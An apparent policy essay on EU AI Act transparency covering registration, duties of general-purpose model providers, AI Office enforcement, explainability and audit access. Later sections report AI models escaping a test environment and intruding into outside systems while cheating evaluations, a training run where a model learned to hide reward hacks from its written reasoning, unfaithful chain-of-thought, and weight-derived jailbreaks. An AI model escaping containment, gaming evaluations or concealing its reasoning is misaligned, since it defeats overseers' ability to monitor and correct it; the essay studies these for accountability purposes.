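Article 6(3) exempts a system with a use listed in Annex III from the high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. A program that files CVs by job title would probably qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, for example by using their data to predict their performance at work.

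The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. It has a strong incentive to claim the exemption, which frees it from the technical documentation, the logs and most other duties. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons, show them to an authority on request, and register the system in the public database.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have abolished that registration, leaving only the duty to document the assessment and hand it over when asked. Parliament and the member states' governments rejected the change, and the preamble to the final law calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

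The CV program shows why they were right. Its maker argues that recruiters make the final choice, so it only does preparatory work. The program's entry in the public register gives its purpose as "ranks applicants by predicted performance" and its exemption as "preparatory task". Anyone who knows the rule on profiling can see that the purpose and the exemption conflict, and can complain. Without the entry, an authority would have to find out that the program existed before it could ask the firm for its reasons.

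The database should also be machine-readable. A trade union could download the entries for every hiring system that its provider has declared not high-risk and search the stated purposes for words such as "score", "rank" and "match". If the search returned 90 of, say, 600 systems, the union could examine those first. Under Article 80 of the Act, authorities are likewise to consider the database when they look for wrongly classified systems.

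The final law cut two fields from these entries. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*, one was a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk, and the other listed the member states where it is on sale. Losing the summary matters more, because a cautious firm will describe its system's purpose as "helps recruiters organise applications", and the reader will then have only the name of an exemption and no reasoning to check. Without the list of countries, a national authority will have more trouble finding the entries that concern it.

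The seven remaining fields are mostly names and contact details, so abolishing registration would have saved little. A stronger objection is that the few systems that matter could be hard to find among thousands of harmless ones, though this is less of a problem when people can search the entries by computer. Registration also doesn't stop a firm from ignoring the law altogether, but an authority can prove in minutes that an entry is missing, whereas it may need months to prove that a system was wrongly classified.

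### What national registers have delivered

Several European governments already run registers of the algorithms they use. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews research on these registers, and the results are mixed. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in 2020, but filled them mainly with uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

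The Netherlands has had a national register since December 2022. A 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, summarised by Peljto and colleagues, found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5 percent of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. Supervisory authorities and civil society groups, the readers most likely to act on an entry, told her that the information was of limited use. Entries can also mislead. Amsterdam's entry for the abandoned Smart Check still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications.

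Nieuwenhuizen did find that filling in an entry benefited the authorities themselves. She calls it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" because it forced civil servants to consider whether the system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks.

Germany has no national register, only a handful of separate platforms. In 2025, the researcher Lorenz wrote a detailed proposal for a German register, with goals that include protecting fundamental rights, making review possible and fitting in with the EU database. Peljto and colleagues turned these goals into checklists for a study published in June 2026. They used the checklists to assess two platforms from outside, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities") and the Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform").

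Both platforms fell short in several respects, above all in what they disclose about training data and risk assessments. Peljto and colleagues conclude that both probably need several changes before they are useful tools for transparency. That conclusion is a little harsh, because using the platforms is voluntary and, judging by the first one's name, they exist partly to advertise what AI can do. In May 2026, about a third of the marketplace's entries described systems that were not in operation.

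The EU database should avoid the worst of these problems. Registration will be compulsory, and authorities will be able to fine a provider that leaves out a high-risk system, so the database is unlikely to stay as empty as the Dutch register did in many towns. But as with the Dutch register, owners write their own entries, and the public cannot see the most sensitive uses by public authorities.

Field 6 asks for a short description of the data without distinguishing the data used to train the system from the data it processes in use. If the software firm writes "CVs and employment records", a reader cannot tell whether the program learned from one company's past hiring decisions. Peljto and colleagues criticise the same fault in Lorenz's proposal, which uses almost the same wording.

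Some systems will never appear in the register because they fall outside the legal definition of AI. Peljto and colleagues point out that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines give linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, as examples of techniques outside that definition. A simple formula that scores applicants could therefore stay off the register even if it is used to reject many people.

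### Should researchers get access too?

Hartmann and colleagues criticize the AI Act because, unlike the DSA, it gives researchers no right to data. This criticism is especially strong for hiring software, because researchers need the cooperation of whoever uses the program, as in the Barcelona audit, and even then the supplier can decline to answer their questions.

The usual defence of secrecy is that competitors would copy the product and users would game it, and Söderlund treats both as legitimate concerns. The concern about copying is stronger here than it was for BOSCO, which a state had written for its own use. The technical documentation of a hiring program could help rivals copy the product, since it describes where the data came from, how the firm cleaned them and which design choices it made. A small firm might then lose an advantage it had spent years building. Firms would also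 write vaguer files if they expected them to be published, and the authority would learn less. Privacy is a further concern, because the training data consist of real people's CVs.

These are good reasons not to publish the file, but weaker reasons to withhold it from a researcher who works on a secure server under a duty of confidence, as the DSA allows. A more practical objection is that the DSA's procedure has been slow even for a few large services, and extending it to thousands of software firms, some with a dozen employees, could overwhelm both the firms and the authorities.

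As a smaller first step, the AI Office could appoint academics to help it monitor the systems it supervises. The AI Omnibus allows it to use independent outside experts for this, although academics could take part only by invitation and in confidence. Lawmakers could also add a field to the public entry showing the test results by group that Annex IV already requires. A table of how often a hiring program rejects suitable men, women, older applicants and people with career gaps would not reveal the code or anyone's CV, or allow a competitor to rebuild the product.

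## General-purpose AI models: what the AI Office can demand

A firm that sells a hiring program may have built it on a large language model from a company such as OpenAI, Google or Mistral, and may know little about the data that model was trained on. The AI Act calls these general-purpose AI models, because they can do many different tasks and work inside many products, and it places separate duties on their providers. The delay to the high-risk rules did not affect these duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

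### One model, three audiences

Article 53 requires the provider to prepare different information for different readers. Annex XI lists what the provider must document for the AI Office and national authorities, which receive the documentation only if they ask for it. Annex XII lists what the provider must give to companies that build on the model. The provider must also publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

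| Subject | AI Office, on request | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training data | Type, origin, selection, cleaning and checks for bias | Type, origin and cleaning | A summary |
| Main design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | No | No |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No | No |
| Safety testing of the most advanced models | Yes | No | No |

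The bias checks matter to the hiring firm because it has to show that its own program does not discriminate. Annex XII does not entitle the firm to know how the model's provider checked for bias. The firm can still argue that it needs this information, because Article 53 also requires the provider to give it a good understanding of the model's limitations.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights public do not have to prepare the two files unless the model is among the most advanced. They must still publish the summary. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

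Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls "models with systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these harms.

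A model presumptively belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the fragments of text in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it needs about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. The provider must then notify the Commission. Outsiders who suspect that a provider failed to do so need both numbers to check, and the law does not require the provider to publish either of them exactly.

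### What a training summary reveals

Providers must write the public summary on a template from the AI Office. They report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the middle one being one billion to ten trillion tokens. They must name large public datasets and their own web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. They must also list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each, although smaller companies may list fewer. They mostly need to state only whether they used licensed data and whether they used data from users.

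If a crawler took text from 4 million domains, the provider lists the 400,000 that supplied the most. A national newspaper will probably be on the list, but the list does not show which of its articles the crawler took. A small beekeeping blog will probably not be on it, and the blogger cannot tell whether the crawler skipped her blog or took too little text for it to be listed.

OpenAI's summary under a similar California law is much less detailed. Since January 2026, that law has required a "high-level summary" on twelve subjects. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, datasets licensed from other companies, synthetic data (generated by AI models), and data from users and human labellers.

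OpenAI states in its summary that it trains on some user data, which is useful to know before typing anything private into a chatbot. But novelists cannot use the summary to find out whether their books are in the data, patients cannot find out whether their medical details are, and researchers cannot compare how well the data represent different groups of people.

Companies have reasons to be vague about their training data. Copyright holders are suing AI developers, and a precise list of sources could help their cases. xAI, the company behind Grok, also argues that California's law forces it to reveal trade secrets. A federal court rejected its challenge in March 2026, and xAI has appealed. The trade-secret argument is stronger for data that a company bought or commissioned than for public websites, which any rival can crawl, though choosing which sites to use may have taken some skill.

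Orr doubts that a more detailed list would make companies accountable, because it would show what they included but not why. Nobody outside these companies knows how their crawlers decide which pages to fetch first. Research on other crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites. This is a good objection for someone who studies bias, but a copyright holder mostly wants to know whether a company took her work, and she could find that out from a complete list.

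By August 2026, many providers had not filled in the template properly and had supplied only sketchy information about their training data, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, turns the Act's duties into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign and must show compliance in some other way. The Commission has warned companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information.

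The Code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which combines the two annexes. The form marks each item as information for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model.

The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Each signatory writes a framework that explains how it will identify risks and what level of risk it would accept. The framework must also show who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

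Before it releases a model, the company sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Independent outside evaluators must normally also test the model. The company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company publishes summaries of the framework and the report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

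These reports still leave a lot to the company's judgement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's published report on its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but when a model refuses a task in a capability test, the tester cannot tell whether the model could have done it. OpenAI counted such refusals as successes.

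Suppose a model attempts 100 dangerous tasks in a laboratory test. It completes 30, fails at 20 and refuses 50. The tester can report any of these results:

| How the tester treats refusals | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As successes | 80% |
| Leaves them out | 60% |
| As failures | 30% |

OpenAI disclosed its choice, which is the cautious one because it avoids mistaking unwillingness for inability. But if another company counted refusals as failures, its model would look much less dangerous than OpenAI's even if the two behaved identically. Martino Lena objects that the Code lets providers decide which choices are relevant enough to disclose and how to describe them. She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points in a model's development where providers make such judgements, and to require every provider to explain its choices at each point.

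Her proposal would make the reports easier to compare. It would not tell the AI Office whether the numbers in them are correct.

### From dialogue to fines

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses with a provider how to assess and reduce risks. It has held them since 2025, and the European Commission calls them "a first tool of choice". Until August 2026, they depended on providers' willingness to cooperate. The EU asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

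If dialogue is not enough, the AI Office can formally request documents and information under Article 91. It must say why it wants them, specify what it needs and set a deadline.

Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself if the information it has received is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can prompt such an investigation by sending an alert. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Article 92 does not mention the weights, though "other technical means" could arguably cover them.

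The Office could learn a lot even from black-box access. Suppose a provider reports that its model refused all 200 dangerous requests in a test. A model that complied with 1.5 percent of such requests would have about a 5 percent chance of refusing all 200, because 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If the Office sends 3,000 requests and the model refuses them all, the same reasoning lowers the highest plausible failure rate to 0.1 percent. These figures assume that the requests resemble those that real attackers would send, which no sample can guarantee. The Office can also write requests in Hungarian or Maltese if the provider tested only in English.

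Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a provider that withholds information, gives misleading answers or blocks an evaluation, even if the model turns out to be safe. This is sensible, because if the fine for refusing access were much lower than the fine for breaking the safety rules, a company with something to hide would refuse.

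### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

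Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked companies how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies, including companies that had not published the training summary, how they comply with copyright rules. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and after that it can impose a fine.

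Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. In October she disclosed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests to these two companies followed security incidents that summer. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that they were trying to cheat on their own evaluation. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office considered insufficient.

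It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The law generally exempts tests that a company runs before release, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether it applies to models that escape from testing. The exemption is harder to defend if a model was already on sale when the company tested it, and one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol. To judge whether the exemption applies, outsiders would have to know which versions were available in the EU at the time. The Commission declined to say, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), but its spokesman said at the same press briefing that it can recall models in extreme cases.

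In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which OpenAI had itself said of GPT-6 Astra. Martino Lena notes that the company released the model anyway and relied mainly on its being well aligned, meaning not inclined to cause harm.

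The public knows about these requests mostly from interviews, a spokesman's remarks and press reports. It has not seen the full questions or the answers. Secrecy is understandable where an answer describes how a company protects its model weights from theft. That reason does not apply to the number of incidents, or to a list of companies that have not published a training summary, since anyone can already see which summaries are missing.

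The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and another for companies that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. The hiring firm could use the second if its supplier refused to hand over the Annex XII information.

### ChatGPT under two laws

OpenAI's models fall under the AI Act, and ChatGPT, the service through which most people use them, will soon also face the strictest duties of the DSA. It was designated a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the number required for designation, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

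The new duties start in January 2027, four months after the designation, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will then have to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks, hire auditors every year and keep a public archive of the advertisements it has begun to sell. If OpenAI takes a year to complete the first audit and another three months to publish the risk and audit reports, they will appear in spring 2028.

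Researchers will be able to apply to Coimisiún na Meán for ChatGPT's unpublished data. They could ask, for example, which news sites ChatGPT cites and how often users click through to them. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is using the same procedure to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. The right to collect public data will probably be less useful for ChatGPT than for X, because most of what ChatGPT writes appears only in private conversations.

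The scope of the designation is uncertain. ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service" without separating its functions. When the Commission designated Snapchat, it included the social network but not private messages. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a system related to search. If OpenAI does not have to, some harms could be covered by neither law. The Next Web gives the example of a teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot. This is not a systemic risk as the AI Act defines it, and it may not count as a search engine risk either.

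Even on a broad reading, each law gives access to a different part of the evidence. Suppose ChatGPT tells thousands of voters that polling stations close at eight when they close at six. With DSA data, researchers could count the wrong answers and see which websites ChatGPT relied on, but they could not demand to know how OpenAI trained the model. The AI Office could, but it would have no particular reason to ask unless someone told it about the wrong answers. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the AI Office and the Commission's DSA team connect their risk assessments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Since both belong to the Commission, this should not require a new law.

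### Are companies disclosing more?

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of what model developers disclose. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover how the company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be because the researchers added harder questions and new companies to the index, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Training data remained one of the subjects companies disclosed least about, as Orr also notes.

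The scores are weak evidence about the AI Act, since the researchers published them four months after the duties began and eight months before anyone could enforce the duties. The index also counts only what companies make public, so a company could send the AI Office a complete file and gain no points. A high score does not mean that a model is safe, because a company can earn points by disclosing poor test results.

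American rules divide information between the public and the government differently. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. This guarantees Californians more published information than the AI Act guarantees Europeans, but the state is less able to verify it because SB 53 includes no power to test models like the one in Article 92 of the AI Act. A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The federal government may therefore see a model earlier than the AI Office does. But it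 has refused to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), so the public cannot judge even the rules of the tests.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Stan reported in July 2026 that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, and the New York Times put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 in September. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph adds that the Commission's DSA team started with more staff and with experience from years of competition cases. The AI Office must supervise some AI systems as well as models.

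The Office can call on the Scientific Panel and its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying that AI-enabled systems are safe. But panel members have other jobs, and Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

A unit of this size can probably ask good questions, and the November request about monitoring suggests that its staff follow the companies' technical reports closely. Testing takes far more work. If a thorough evaluation took six people two months, 36 people working on nothing else could complete 36 a year. The unit also has to hold dialogues, read companies' safety reports and follow up incidents, so it could manage only a fraction of that number.

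This leaves the Office dependent on what companies tell it. In an open letter in November, Pour Demain, other organisations and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and they urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

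Placing evaluators inside the companies is one way to get more from a small staff. Hungary has proposed sending EU safety teams into the leading laboratories, Anthropic's chief executive has committed his company to embedded outside evaluators, and the European AI Office has organised a workshop on the subject. An evaluator in the laboratory could watch a test as it happens and ask for it to be repeated, instead of reading about it afterwards. She might also see incidents in unreleased models, where the AI Office's powers are least certain. But if she is there only because the company invited her, it can restrict what she sees or ask her to leave. Anthropic made its commitment only days after withholding its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK's AI Security Institute before release.

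## Large language models: when full access does not explain an output

An evaluator inside an AI company may have access to all of a model's weights and still be unable to tell why it gave a particular answer. Many outsiders are in the same position, because some companies let anyone download their models' weights. If the warehouse company's CV-scoring program ran on such a model, the rejected applicant could hire an expert to inspect all of it, but the expert could not identify which part of the model led to her rejection.

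### Why nobody can read weights like code

A reader of the hypothetical subsidy program could find the line of code that left out victims of terrorism, but a large language model has no such line. Its code is fairly short, mostly tells the computer to multiply and add numbers, and would look much the same if the developer had trained the model on recipes instead of CVs. What the model learned is in its weights, which are numbers set during training rather than written by a programmer.

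When a model processes a CV, it converts the words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to activity in the human brain, which is also hard to decode. Superposition is one probable reason activations are hard to decode. According to this hypothesis, summarised in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a model represents more features than it has numbers to hold them, so the features overlap.

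Suppose a tiny model has only two numbers in which to record three facts about an applicant:

| Fact | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift licence | 1 | 0 |
| Night work | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Career gap | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The model adds up the rows that apply. An applicant with a licence and night work gets 0.5 and 0.87, and one with a licence and a career gap gets 0.5 and −0.87. The first number is the same for both, so it can't show on its own whether there is a gap. A reader who has the table can work out the facts from the two numbers together, as long as only a few apply at once. If all three apply, both numbers are zero, the same as if none did. A real model has thousands of numbers at every step, and the expert is not given the table.

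The weights are still useful because she can experiment with them. She can run her own copy as often as she likes, retrain it, or change its activations and see how the score changes. She can also train a probe, a simple program that tries to predict from the activations whether a CV contains a career gap. If the probe succeeds, the model contains that information but may not use it. To find out whether it does, she has to remove the information and check whether the score changes.

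### Three explanations of one refusal

Explanations can conflict even when everyone can read the rule. Suppose a bank refuses credit only if an applicant's income is low and her debt is high. An applicant who meets both conditions wants to know how much each contributed to the refusal.

Programs that produce post-hoc explanations often do so by changing the inputs. Suppose a system refuses a loan to an applicant with a low income and a high debt. One method removes one factor at a time. The applicant would have got the loan with either a normal income or a low debt, so each factor receives a credit of 1. Another method starts from someone with a normal income and a low debt, and adds one factor at a time. Neither a low income nor a high debt leads to a refusal on its own, so each receives a credit of 0.

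Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a popular compromise. The method adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | Credit to low income | Credit to high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0 | 1 |
| Debt first, then income | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bank could truthfully tell her that her income was decisive, that it made no difference by itself, or that it accounted for half of the refusal.

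Shapley values also depend on the starting point. If the bank compares her with a customer who has a low income and little debt, debt receives the full 1 and income receives 0, because their incomes do not differ. If it compares her with a well-paid customer who has high debt, income receives the full 1. A bank accused of shutting out poor people would prefer the first comparison.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, show that this freedom is greater in realistic models. They used four methods to explain one person's result from a model with 12 inputs. The methods disagreed widely. For example, one gave heavy weight to the first input, while another ranked the ninth input highest. The researchers argue that for a complicated model, there is no single true reason that a better method could uncover.

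Whether this matters depends on who is explaining and to whom. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation and can try all four methods. A bank that expects an applicant to contest its decision benefits from giving the explanation that is hardest to contest, and it chooses the method, the settings and the comparison group. It can arrive at that explanation without lying, and the applicant would probably never notice.

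Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for such disputes. An examiner can check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, but she can do little more without querying the model, and if she can query it, she might as well test its decisions directly.

This conclusion is a little too broad for simple systems. With the invented three-factor credit score, the agency could give an exact explanation that a regulator could verify, although it could still choose which of several true changes to mention. A law could limit this choice by prescribing one method and one comparison group for every bank. That would make explanations easier to compare, but a bank could still adjust its model so that the method gave a convenient answer.

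Bordt and colleagues also observe that an explainer has more reason to be truthful when the exchange continues. An applicant usually asks for an explanation once, but a regulator who collects a bank's explanations for years can notice that they never mention neighbourhood and start testing whether it affects the bank's decisions.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that matched a complicated model in every case could replace it. A simpler explanation must be wrong about some people, and the person relying on it doesn't know whether she is one of them. Rudin also disputed the common belief that accuracy requires complexity. When the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, such as age and number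 of previous convictions, a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a complicated model.

Bordt and colleagues partly agree. If society is unwilling to leave the owner of a black box any discretion, the only solution they see is to forbid the black box and favour interpretable models. But they warn that excluding black boxes from all high-risk uses might unduly hinder innovation in fields such as health care, where a less interpretable model may make better diagnoses.

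Another reply to Rudin is that a readable model can still be a bad one. Amsterdam could read its Smart Check model but did not foresee that the bias would reverse in the pilot. The example does not refute Rudin's argument, since nobody suggests that a less readable model would have done better, but it shows that readable models still need trials.

The most serious limit of Rudin's argument is that it would rule out large language models, because nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that can hold a conversation or summarise a contract. The argument is strong for credit and benefits, where the inputs are already facts in a table, and an authority that buys a black box for those decisions should have to show what it gains.

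Some uses of language models allow a compromise. A hiring firm could have a model extract facts from each CV, such as "31 months of warehouse work" and "forklift licence", and then calculate the score from those facts with a published formula. The applicant could check the facts against her CV and correct any mistakes. The model might still misread foreign CVs more often than domestic ones, but testers could measure this by having people extract the same facts from a sample of CVs and comparing the results.

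### When a model writes down its reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. An applicant or a judge might see it as the record they need of how the model reached its answer, because it is in plain language and comes before the answer. Researchers call it faithful if it matches the process that actually produced the answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models rely on their written reasoning by altering it, for example by inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. A model that gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake probably did not rely on that part of the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes another test from the same work, which replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler. In the 2023 study,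 models relied heavily on their reasoning for some tasks and largely ignored it for others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues added a clue to a question that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to that answer, the clue had evidently influenced it, but in most of these cases the written reasoning did not mention the clue. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, cite the study as a reason why auditors cannot always rely on written reasoning to learn why a model made a mistake.

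Other results are more encouraging. Chua and Evans (*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, 2025) found that three models trained to reason at length described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than models without such training, though they caution that the tasks were artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also finds such models more faithful, though not entirely so. It looks for contradictions, such as a model answering yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with plausible reasons each time.

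Shah and Farquhar (2026), who work on safety at Google DeepMind, attribute much of this pattern to task difficulty in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. Their team argues that written reasoning is often unfaithful on easy tasks because the model does not need it. On a hard task, the model cannot get the answer without working through the steps, so the relevant information has to appear in the text. The team's experiments support this.

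That helps people who monitor a model for elaborate plots, but it helps a rejected applicant less. A capable model can score a CV without writing out any steps, so its written reasoning is least trustworthy on this kind of task.

A hiring firm can test whether a model's written reasons omit a factor that affected its decisions. Suppose a model recommends 500 applicants for interview and gives written reasons for every decision. The firm adds a thirteen-month career gap to all 500 CVs, and the model now rejects 80 of them. Because language models can give different answers to the same question, the firm also resubmits the original CVs, and the model rejects 15. The gap therefore accounts for about 65 rejections. If the written reasons mention the gap in only 12 of the 80 rejections, at least about 53 applicants would receive reasons that omit the factor that led to their rejection.

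### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Developers can make reasoning less faithful without intending to. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. The model could earn a high score through reward hacks, which are shortcuts that satisfy the scoring software without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests only because it contains the expected answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google penalised these shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

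According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

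An inspector who had only the written reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were disappearing, although they had become more common. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Shah and Farquhar report that the industry now has a tentative consensus that this reasoning is worth preserving.

If a hiring model writes that an applicant "may want children soon", an authority has a very good reason to investigate. But the absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that the model ignored the applicant's sex. Laws that treat reasoning records as evidence should therefore not let a company defend itself against a discrimination claim with the written reasoning alone. They should require it to show how the model treats matched applicants.

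Investigators also need to know whether the developer trained the model to avoid certain statements in its reasoning. The developer knows this and could record it in the technical documentation. A law that punished companies for the text of a reasoning record rather than for the decision would give them a motive to do deliberately what Google did by accident.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outsiders who can only query a model will miss too much. They distinguish several kinds of access:

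| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test questions and attempts to provoke harmful answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each next word | Better-informed attacks |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the internals, run on the developer's servers | Nearly everything below, without a copy of the weights |
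| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | Attacks calculated from the weights, retraining and study of the internals |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Evidence about where a problem came from |

Their main argument is that black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but not that it is absent. A language model accepts more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

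An auditor who has the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use those calculations to find inputs that make the model fail. These inputs are often strings of nonsense that no human tester would think of. Researchers used this method to find some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. They calculated the attacks on a model with public weights, then found that they also worked on the two closed models.

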